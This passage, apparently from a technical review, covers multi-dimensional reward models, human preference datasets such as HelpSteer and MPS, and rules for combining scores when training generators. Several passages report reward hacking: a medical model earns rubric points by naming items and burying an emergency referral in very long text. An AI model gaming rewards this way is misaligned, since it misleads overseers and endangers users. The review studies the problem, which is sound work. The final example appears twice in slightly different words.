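Faithfulness has a larger weight than all the other questions combined, whose weights add up to 2.244. A large weight doesn't always mean a large influence. For example, almost no image is empty, so the second question rarely separates two images. If two images differ only in that one is monotonous, the model gives the other a 55% chance of being preferred.

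Fitting weights to overall preferences can also give safety too little weight. An image that fails every safety question loses only 0.027, less than it would lose for not being symmetrical. Safety evidently had very little effect on people's choices in these datasets, perhaps because few of the images were harmful, so a developer who needs a safe generator can't rely on weights like these.

Zero weights are also hard to interpret. Realism may have a weight of zero because other questions already capture it, because people didn't care about it, or because the model judges it badly. The model clearly judges hands badly. It was right only 26% of the time about whether hands were "essentially correct" and 38% of the time about whether they avoided obvious errors, both worse than guessing. Both questions ended up with a weight of zero, so the wrong answers at least don't affect the score.

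VisionReward agreed with people on 81.7% of pairs in the HPDv2 benchmark. This was better than GPT-4o (77.5%) but slightly worse than two preference models that score images without answering questions, HPSv2 (83.3%) and MPS (83.5%). On 500 new pairs of images from a single generator, VisionReward came first with 59.5%, excluding ties, compared with 57.6% for PickScore. With so few pairs, a two-point lead could easily be chance. For images, then, VisionReward's separate answers reduce accuracy little, if at all, but don't clearly improve it.

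### Writing a critique before scoring

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, trained a judge with 8 billion parameters to critique an image on each dimension before scoring that dimension from 1 to 4. The dimensions are faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, text rendering and, for edited images, preservation of the original.

People's choices don't come with explanations, so the researchers generated them. They showed a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, two images and told it which one people had preferred, and it wrote a critique justifying the choice. The same model then received the critique without the label and had to name the preferred image. About 72% of the critiques passed this check. The larger model used those critiques as hints to score each image separately. The smaller judge then learned to produce critiques and scores without seeing the label.

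The check is limited because the model received only the text of the critique, not the images, and the text already included scores and a winner for each dimension. A critique could describe a defect that isn't in the losing image and still pass.

Telling the larger model about the human choice improved the finished judge. On the text-to-image part of GenAI-Bench, the judge agreed with people on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 59.3% for a version trained on judgements the larger model made without knowing the human choice.

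Wang and colleagues also claim that the judge provides a better training reward than a scorer that returns only a number. They trained three image generators with each of three rewards. The rewards came from the judge, from MultiReward, which returns a single number without a critique, and from Qwen3-VL-32B, which can write critiques but was not trained on human preferences for this task. The table shows the average of ten category scores on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images follow their prompts.

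| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 |

The paper's own overall scores are higher than these averages for most of the trained generators (for example, 70.3 instead of 67.9 for FLUX.1-dev), but the three rewards rank in the same order either way. Not every score improved. Stable Diffusion's text-rendering score fell from 15.2 to 10.1, even though text rendering is one of the dimensions RationalRewards scores.

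These results show that RationalRewards is a good reward, but they don't show that its critiques are the reason. MultiReward writes no critiques, but it also differs from RationalRewards in training data and underlying model. The comparison with Qwen3-VL-32B mainly shows the value of training on preferences.

EditReward, an image-editing scorer that writes no critiques, is a closer comparison because RationalRewards was trained on part of EditReward's dataset. Training the editor FLUX.1 Kontext with EditReward raised its score on ImgEdit-Bench from 3.52 to 3.66, while RationalRewards raised it to 3.84. However, RationalRewards also learned from a much larger model, which could explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the critiques, the researchers would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs and scores without the critique text.

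Critiques can guide changes to a prompt, which a score without an explanation can't. When Wang and colleagues used them to revise the prompt and generate the image again, FLUX.1 Kontext reached 4.01, compared with 3.84 from training with RationalRewards alone.

### When judges disagree about the same rubric

Even with a fixed rubric, the choice of judge affects the trained generator. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five judges, using the medical and science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each response one overall rating. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 25.7%. The trained versions ranged from 29.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 33.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

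The version trained with GPT-4o-mini led partly because GPT-4o-mini also graded the test. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, graded the same responses, that version fell to 30.8%. The version trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 barely changed, from 33.8% to 33.2%, and took the lead among the single-judge versions.

Much of the disagreement between judges was about strictness. For example, one rubric required a statement that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response arguing that overriding the refusal could be justified, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave it 1.96. The two judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases.

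This leniency shrinks the differences between ratings for the same prompt, and GRPO uses only those differences. When a response that breaks an essential rule still gets 4.99, a correct response has almost no room to score higher. If the leniency raised every rating for a prompt by the same amount, GRPO would cancel it out.

Liu and colleagues tried combining two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek. Averaging their ratings gave 30.7%, between the results for the two judges alone. The full method uses the probability that each judge assigns to every rating. For example, if one judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to 5, its expected rating is 4.4. If the other is split evenly between 1 and 5, its expected rating is 3. The method gives the second judge much less weight because its probabilities are more spread out, so the combined rating is about 4.1 instead of the simple average of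 3.7.

The method also ignores a response if the judges' scores differ by more than a set share of the scale. It does this by replacing the response's reward with the group average, which makes the response's advantage zero. The threshold for the medical questions was 1.2 points, so the method would ignore the response in this example. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the full method reached 36.4%, or 35.5% when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the responses. Both were the best results in the comparison.

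The result depends heavily on the threshold. On a validation set, lowering it from 30% to 25% of the scale cut the score from 36.5% to 23.5%, below the 33.1% reached without dropping anything. Such a sharp change suggests results may vary considerably between training runs, which would also make the differences between single judges less certain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the full method's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

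Dropping disputed responses also has a cost. In the bone-marrow example, DeepSeek had correctly noticed the violation, and training would learn nothing from it.

### Programs that check a requirement

A program is the best choice when a developer can state the requirement as an exact rule. It can count the words in a response or check whether the response is valid JSON, a common data format. For code, it can run a test suite and return either the share of tests passed, or 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Code that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

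To score an image, the program first has to recognise the text or objects in it. If the prompt specifies a sign that reads "OPEN" and the program recognises "OPFN", one of the four letters is wrong, so a score based on the share of correct letters is 0.75.

Rules like these give the same score every time and take little compute, but they cover only what the developer thought to check. A test suite can miss a bug that appears only with unusual inputs, and a strict answer checker may reject "1/2" when the expected answer is "0.5". With images, the recognition model adds errors. If a detector counts two overlapping apples as one, the generator loses reward for a correct picture and may learn to draw apples apart.

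### One shared scorer or several separate ones

A shared scorer usually takes less compute or memory than separate models. With four dimensions and 512 responses per update, four separate models need 2,048 scoring passes and enough memory for all four. A multi-output model needs 512 passes. A judge that answers one question at a time also needs 2,048, but only one model has to be in memory, and adding a dimension can be as simple as writing another question. According to Gong and colleagues, scorers based on CLIP or BLIP typically require a new model for each criterion. But separate models are easier to replace individually, and each can use the data and design that suit its dimension.

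Separate models also reduce the risk that one quality leaks into another's score, but they don't remove it. If labellers tend to call accurate answers clearer, a model trained only on their clarity choices will also score accurate answers as clearer. Limiting a scorer's input is more reliable. The image-only scorer from Ba and colleagues never receives the prompt, so it can't lower an image's aesthetic score for missing an object that the prompt requested. A developer can check any scorer for leakage by changing one quality at a time, for example by replacing a correct fact in response B with a false one and checking whether the response's clarity score falls.

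Neither design guarantees that scores are comparable across prompts. Bradley–Terry training on pairs from the same prompt never compares responses to different prompts, so a good answer to a hard question may score lower than a poor answer to an easy one. This doesn't affect GRPO, which compares responses only within a prompt, but it does affect methods that use a fixed pass mark. Wang and colleagues, for example, revise a prompt whenever any dimension of the image scores below 3. They tried to make their scale consistent by defining each point on it, but acknowledge that the judge may rank two images correctly but give both high scores even when one is clearly worse.

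Scores from different models can also have very different ranges. When Ba and colleagues scored the same images with several models, the average was 0.277 from HPS v2 and 22.03 from PickScore. Training a generator on HPS v2 raised its average HPS v2 score by 0.005, while training on PickScore raised the average PickScore by about 0.69. If a developer added the two scores without rescaling them, HPS v2 would have almost no influence on training.

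## Human judgements and prompts used for training

Most scorers are trained on people's judgements, so their scores depend on who judged which responses and how. Fine-tuning also needs a separate dataset of prompts for the generator to respond to.

The reward models are trained on the judgements dataset, which contains prompts, responses, and labels that rate each response or mark which is better. The practice dataset contains only prompts, some with a rubric or reference answer. Its prompts don't need responses judged in advance, because the reward models score responses during training.

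Human judgements can far outnumber the prompts used for fine-tuning. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained an image scorer on more than five million votes but collected only 10,000 prompts for fine-tuning. With 48 prompts per update and 150 updates, a full training run used at most 7,200 of them. Both stages can also use the same prompts. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a scorer on judged responses and then fine-tuned a language model using the prompts that had produced those responses.

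Poor human judgements make the reward wrong. If the training prompts leave out a type of request, the generator isn't trained on it, even though the reward may be right.

### NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues) describes the 2024 version of NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, which has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. At least three people rated each response, up from one in the original HelpSteer, and two more did so if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, discarded about half of the annotations.

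The table gives agreement between annotators as weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Dimension | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final dataset | Average rating | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.87 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 3.64 | 0.50 |
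| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

Clearer guidelines and better quality control account for much of the improvement. The rest came from removing the 10% of prompts on which annotators still disagreed strongly about helpfulness. This makes the data cleaner, but it also removes some requests on which people's tastes really differ. The average coherence rating is close to the maximum of 4, so these ratings contain little information about which responses are better.

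The latest release, HelpSteer3, replaces the five ratings with one overall choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of responses, for which annotators said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. HelpSteer2 had left out code and languages other than English because its annotators couldn't judge them. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's contractors recruited people with science degrees, software engineers and fluent speakers of 13 languages. A companion dataset contains written feedback on the same responses, so details about individual qualities are still available as text instead of numbers.

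### Ratings and pairs for the same responses

HelpSteer2's annotators also chose the better response in each pair, so ratings and pairwise choices could be compared directly as training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports the accuracy of scorers trained on each format, measured on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A scorer trained on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%. One trained on pairwise choices reached 91.5%, or 92.7% when strong preferences counted more than slight ones. The format therefore made little difference as long as the pairwise data recorded the strength of each preference.

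A scorer trained first on ratings and then on pairwise comparisons reached 93.7%, better than scorers trained on either alone. The comparisons add information because a five-point scale is coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Ratings can show that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, but RewardBench can't measure this advantage because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested it with small scorers trained on the original HelpSteer. One version learned the differences between responses to a prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. The version without the averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%. But when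 each version selected the best 30% of responses across all prompts, the version with the averages chose responses that people had rated 0.12 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale.

This advantage matters for filtering a dataset but not for GRPO, and it depends on the ratings reflecting differences between prompts. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings is between prompts, compared with almost none in HelpSteer2's. HelpSteer2's ratings may differ so little between prompts because its annotators rated both responses to a prompt one after the other and graded them relative to each other.

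### An image dataset with four labels per comparison

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, built the dataset behind the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), an image scorer that can judge several dimensions. It contains 918,315 comparisons between images from nine generators. Annotators saw two images for the same prompt and rated each from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

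- **Aesthetics:** composition, light, colour, clarity and style.
- **Detail quality:** textures, blur, and distortions of objects, faces and hands.
- **Semantic alignment:** whether the image matches the prompt, with nothing missing or superfluous.
- **Overall quality:** the annotator's general judgement, including personal taste.

Three of the 170 annotators judged each pair, for a total of about 22 million ratings, or roughly 130,000 per annotator. Another 28 people checked a fifth of the work.

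The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences. The image with the higher rating got 1 and the other got 0, with 0.5 each for a tie. This removes differences between strict and lenient annotators but discards the size of the gap, so ratings of 5 and 1 count the same as ratings of 4 and 3. In early experiments reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, scorers trained on pairs derived from ratings performed worse than those trained on pairs that annotators had chosen directly.

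Separate labels are most useful when they favor different outputs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a picture of Venice is more attractive than the alternative but matches the prompt less well. A single overall label would not show what the annotator gave up by choosing either image.

The researchers also balanced the subjects of the prompts. After filtering, they had 13,065 prompts about characters but only 2,597 about food. They had GPT-4 write 14,332 more prompts for the rarer categories, which brought the number about food to 7,641. More than a fifth of the final prompts came from GPT-4 rather than from users.

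### How an overall impression colours every rating

An annotator who likes a response tends to rate everything about it more highly. This is the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. For example, someone who enjoys reading response B to the blue-sky prompt might give it 4 for correctness, but would give it 3 after checking the physics carefully. A scorer trained on many such ratings learns the same mistake, and the generator can then raise its correctness score by writing more readably.

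HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness could be a halo effect. Wang and colleagues instead attribute it to nearly all the responses being coherent, which leaves accuracy to largely determine how helpful they are. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations. Helpfulness correlates only weakly with complexity and verbosity, but this doesn't rule out a halo effect, because a high rating on those dimensions isn't praise. A better test would have different people rate correctness and helpfulness, then check whether the correlation falls by more than ordinary disagreement between raters would explain.

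Asking annotators detailed questions can also influence their overall judgement. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that when annotators had a list of errors to check for, their overall scores were more closely related to those errors. HelpSteer2's annotators rated five dimensions before choosing the better response, so the list of dimensions may have affected their choices.

Language models have similar problems when they score text. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human scores. When a model scored several qualities in one answer, the later scores agreed less with experts' scores. Irrelevant information can also affect a model's judgements. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that a famous backer's endorsement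 changed a language model's assessments of business models by 12 to 13 percentage points.

A developer can reduce the problem by assigning each dimension to a different annotator, or to a separate call to the judge model. One rating then can't directly influence the next, although a person who rates only correctness still notices that a text is pleasant to read. This costs more, because each annotator has to read the whole response.

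### Labels from people and labels from models

Models can label far more responses than people can for the same money. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V rate images on prompt following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness. They averaged the four ratings and trained a scorer on the resulting preferences. It predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 70.5% across three datasets, compared with 70.4% for PickScore and 71.3% for HPS v2, which were both trained on human choices.

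These averages can hide a bias towards the labelling model's preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared its best scorer with another whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. The two were within 2.2 percentage points of each other on difficult test pairs labelled by humans, but the other scorer led by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4. A developer who used the same model to label both the training and test data would mistake this advantage for better judgement.

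Current judge models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but they still apply criteria differently from people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators decided which facts about a user were relevant to a prompt. They marked about 20% of the facts as relevant on average, while the judge models marked 40% to 60%.

Labels from a model are safest for narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether an image contains three apples. For taste and overall preference, a developer needs at least a sample of human labels to measure how far the model's judgements differ from people's.

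### When detailed labels help

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* that labels for several qualities don't always produce a better scorer than one overall label. They used about 5,000 images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One scorer learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as distortion, brightness and whether the objects matched the prompt, and then combined these into an overall score.

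The direct scorer predicted people's ratings better and needed fewer labels. In a second test, people compared the newly generated images that each scorer rated highest. They preferred the direct scorer's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed scorer's 24.9%, and were unsure 49.5% of the time. The disadvantage of detailed labels was therefore much less clear on new images.

The detailed labels in this study came from models rather than people and may have been wrong. The researchers also didn't know whether the 12 qualities were the ones that mattered to the people who rated the images. To separate these problems, they ran another experiment in which fixed, artificial rules defined a good image using three of the model-labelled qualities: whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic.

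| Qualities labelled | Result compared with learning only the final verdict |
|---|---|
| The three that determined the verdict | Better |
| Those three and the other image qualities | Better, but the extra labels added little |
| Only qualities that played no part in the verdict | Much worse |

Detailed labels helped when they covered the qualities that determined the overall judgement, but developers rarely know in advance which qualities determine people's real preferences.

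The study also timed the annotators, who took an average of 53 seconds to choose the better of two images overall and 186 seconds in total to compare them on eight separate qualities. Much of that time produced no useful label. Annotators were unsure which image was funnier 98.6% of the time, compared with 31.3% for which was more distorted. A small trial like this can show which qualities to drop before a developer pays for a large dataset.

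Results from HelpSteer2 are also mixed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a scorer trained on helpfulness alone reached 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five dimensions. In the original HelpSteer2 work, a larger scorer did about one point better with a weighted sum of all five than with helpfulness alone, but the researchers had searched for the weights that gave the best RewardBench result, which favours the weighted sum.

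Later evidence for text is more favourable to detailed judgements. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used HelpSteer3's written feedback, in which annotators mentioned whatever they considered important. They used a language model to turn the feedback into yes/no labels for qualities such as clarity or accuracy. They kept a label only if all the annotators had made a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million labels to about 100,000.

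They then trained a scorer on these labels and compared it with a preference model trained on overall choices for the same prompts and responses. The scorer achieved 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, against 78.5% and 68.9% for the preference model. However, the researchers told the scorer which quality to judge for each type of test question. When they had it always judge accuracy, its scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%, still above the preference model's.

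The generator results are similar. Training the language model Qwen3-32B with a judge that used the detailed labels raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the preference model raised it to 47.5. Unlike the preference model, the judge also reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

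Annotators' own reasons are more likely than a list fixed in advance to cover the qualities that matter, which may be why detailed judgements helped here and not in Collins and colleagues' first experiment. All of these studies test whether detailed judgements help predict if a response is good overall. A developer who wants to control safety separately needs safety labels even if they don't improve that prediction.

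### How more votes and better prompts affected an image generator

Ban and colleagues measured how both datasets affect the finished generator. The votes came from Arena, a website where visitors compare images from competing generators. Each vote gives only an overall preference, without labels for individual qualities. The researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, with the preference scorer and two rubric-based rewards. A judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared images from the generator before and after this training on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall improvement.

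| Votes used to train the scorer | Generator's win rate |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 0.537 |
| About 100,000 | 0.607 |
| About 500,000 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 0.642 |

Increasing the number of votes from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the win rate by 7 percentage points. The next 5.5 million votes raised it by half as much. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 0.6 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes is negligible and the final gain is uncertain.

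The researchers ran each training setup only once, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The three smaller scorers were versions of the largest one saved partway through its training. A scorer trained several times over on the same 10,000 votes might have done better than the version trained on them once.

The researchers took the practice prompts from real Arena requests and had a model remove those that were too vague, depended on another image, centred on obscure names or weren't in English. They write that training on unfiltered prompts made the generator degrade substantially faster, but the only figure they give is a modest gap. The generator trained on 100,000 unfiltered prompts finished 0.036 behind the one trained on 10,000 filtered prompts. The test prompts had passed the same filter, which probably favoured the second generator. The comparison doesn't show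 which generator would do better on the short or non-English requests that the filter removed.

The researchers also trained on a subset of 1,000 prompts, using the public scorer PickScore instead of their own. They trained one version without special checks for reward hacking and one with them, then averaged the two versions' parameters. They used GPT-5.4 as a second judge of the same generators.

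| Generator | Gemini, 1,000 prompts | Gemini, 10,000 prompts | GPT-5.4, 1,000 prompts | GPT-5.4, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checks | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| With the checks | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.510 | 0.585 |
| Average of the two | 0.615 | 0.626 | 0.604 | 0.623 |

The small set recovered most of the gain in Gemini's evaluation, and the version with the checks did slightly better on it. GPT-5.4's evaluation showed larger losses for both separate versions. A thousand prompts are evidently enough for useful experiments, but these results don't show that the other 9,000 are unnecessary.

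### Choosing judgements and prompts

Prompts from users are a better starting point than invented ones, but common topics can crowd out the rest. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA took prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, sorted them into about 1,000 topics, and sampled equally from each. It also sampled equally from each level of difficulty, except that it gave the hardest prompts double weight. As a result, rare requests make up a larger share of the training prompts than of the prompts users write. A test set should also include a sample in natural proportions, to show how well the generator serves its typical users.

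**Prompts on which qualities conflict are useful for training.** If the generator can do well on every dimension at once, training on the prompt reveals little about the trade-offs. The blue-sky prompt was useful because a fuller explanation could exceed its 100-word limit. For images, Ban and colleagues had a model label how much freedom each prompt left. "Cat in red moccasins" leaves room for extra scenery, while a request for a pixel-art spaceship with no background rules it out, even if scenery would make the picture more attractive. About 31% of their prompts were strict in this way. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

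A scorer trained on old responses may not recognise a newer generator's faults, so it helps to collect human judgements of the current generator's responses. Many of the MPS images, for instance, came from early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose typical errors differ from those of current systems. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their trained generator and found two recurring faults, which were garbled, unrequested text and photographic images when the prompt specified another style. A developer can have people compare a few hundred fresh pairs at intervals during training and check how often the scorer agrees with them. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If agreement has dropped, the developer can add the new pairs to the scorer's training data.

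**Some prompts should be kept out of training.** All responses to a prompt should go into the same part of the data, as in Collins and colleagues' study, so that the scorer isn't tested on prompts it was trained on. The generator needs two held-out sets of prompts, one for choosing the best version and one for measuring the final result. Ban and colleagues used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best of five saved versions and to report its win rate, which tends to overstate the result slightly.

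## Combining several scores into one reward

After the scorers grade a response, the training program must combine the scores into one number. The combination rule determines whether a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. The table lists five common rules, where s is a score and w is a weight.

| Rule | Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … | A gain on any dimension can offset a loss on another |
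| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … | A zero on any dimension makes the reward zero |
| Minimum | the lowest of s₁, s₂, … | Only the weakest dimension counts |
| Prompt-dependent gate | w₁s₁ + g × w₂s₂, where g is 1 or 0 depending on the prompt | A score counts only for prompts it suits |
| Veto | Unchanged, unless a check finds a fault, which cancels some or all of the reward | The fault costs reward, but avoiding it earns nothing extra |

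Developers often mix these rules. A gate can also depend on another score, for example when brevity counts only if the answer is correct.

### Sums, products and minimums

The next table applies the first three rules to the four responses to the blue-sky prompt, with equal weights and no rescaling of the advantages.

| Response | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage | Minimum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
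| A (0.9, 0.4, 1) | 2.3 | +0.125 | 0.36 | +0.068 | 0.4 | +0.075 |
| B (0.6, 0.9, 1) | 2.5 | +0.325 | 0.54 | +0.248 | 0.6 | +0.275 |
| C (0.9, 0.8, 0) | 1.7 | −0.475 | 0 | −0.293 | 0 | −0.325 |
| D (0.3, 0.9, 1) | 2.2 | +0.025 | 0.27 | −0.023 | 0.3 | −0.025 |

All three rules rank the responses in the same order, but the sum reinforces D, the mostly wrong answer, while the product and the minimum discourage it.

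With a sum, C wins if length has a small enough weight, but with a product, C's reward stays at 0 for any positive weights. Multiplying one factor in a product by a constant scales every response's reward equally, so a weight has to be an exponent, and zero to any positive power is still zero. Squaring correctness, for example, gives A and B the same reward, 0.324, but leaves C at 0.

The rules also reward improvements differently. Raising either B's correctness or its clarity by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum. The extra correctness adds 0.09 to the product and the extra clarity adds 0.06, so improving the weaker score raises the product more. The extra correctness adds 0.1 to the minimum, and the extra clarity adds nothing.

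Smoother versions exist of both the product and the minimum. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules that meet several requirements at once, uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. It also uses a soft minimum:

soft minimum = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−k·s₁) + e^(−k·s₂) + …)

A larger k makes this behave more like a true minimum. With k = 10, a small improvement to B's correctness raises the reward about 20 times as much as the same improvement to its clarity.

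Products and minimums also have drawbacks. If every response to a prompt breaks the length limit, they all get zero and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt, while a sum still separates the good explanations from the bad. If one scorer wrongly gives a zero, the whole reward is zero regardless of the other scores. Products also need non-negative scores, because two scores of −1 multiply to +1.

Transforming scores before adding them can make the sum behave like a product. For example, adding the scores' logarithms ranks responses in the same order as multiplying the scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tested a related transformation on two rewards and found that it worked better than adding the raw scores. The advantage appeared even when the generator had moved little from its starting point and had hardly begun to exploit the rewards, so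 the researchers attribute it mainly to the transformed sum requiring both qualities at once.

### Equal weights without equal influence

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, even when a single judge scores every criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score each criterion by the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A judge may be very confident about one criterion and hesitant about another. If satisfying the first raises its score by 20 and satisfying the second raises its score by 5, the first counts four times as much. With Mistral-7B as the judge, satisfying a criterion raised its score by an average of 22 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of about 9.

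Rescaling the scores so that the gap is the same for every criterion can make the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't normally have, the share of groups in which every response was in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that a small gap often means the judge is unsure, and dividing by a small number magnifies the judge's errors.

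Their alternative caps how far any single criterion can separate two responses in a group, which removes extreme differences and leaves moderate ones unchanged. Of the methods they compared, it gave the best rankings and, when used as a GRPO reward, the best writing scores. The next section covers an approach that normalises each dimension separately.

### How easy points pay for a serious failure

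Qualities compensate for each other when a high score on one makes up for a low score on another. This is often desirable, since a slightly dull answer that is unusually accurate may deserve a high reward. But if a patient needs an ambulance, advice about rest and fluids can't make up for failing to tell them to call one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the effect by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted sum and testing it on HealthBench. Coverage, the score on the detailed criteria for each prompt, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. These criteria resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the emergency referral shouldn't be buried in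 text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. So the incentive to name items without discussing them was visible before any training. The easy criteria added as much to the reward as the hard ones, and a model can satisfy "mentions hydration" far more reliably than "makes the right triage decision".

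They then kept the criteria but changed how they combined the scores. In one version, they sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it held. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave one score. Their own method rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which works as a veto on that group.

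| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

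Changing the weights or shortening the responses made almost no difference, but every change to the combination rule helped. Grouping works because the reward for satisfying one criterion depends on whether the others are satisfied. If a group has three criteria and the model satisfies two of them half the time each, satisfying the third earns the group's credit only a quarter of the time. The model therefore gains much more from satisfying the last unmet criterion in a group than from satisfying an easy criterion in isolation.

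However, no version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. The group scores are still added together, so a generator can make up for failing one group by satisfying another, and the responses were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. The strict all-or-nothing rule also wasn't essential, because a version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3.

Compensation did less damage in other fields. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Weighted sums are riskiest when one omission can make the whole response useless or dangerous.

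### Trade-offs that no weights can select

Even with accurate judges and successful training, a weighted sum can rule out a compromise that is on the Pareto front. Suppose a generator can answer a medical question in three ways, scored for accuracy and clarity. An expert answer gets (1, 0), a simplified answer gets (0, 1) and a compromise gets (0.4, 0.4). No answer beats another on one score without losing on the other, so all three are on the Pareto front. But if the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the compromise always gets a reward of 0.4, while the better of the other two gets at least 0.5.

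Suppose an expert answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, a simplified answer scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.4 on both. If the reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on clarity, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the compromise never gets the highest reward. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the compromise gets the highest reward, because it receives 0.4 and the other two answers receive 0.

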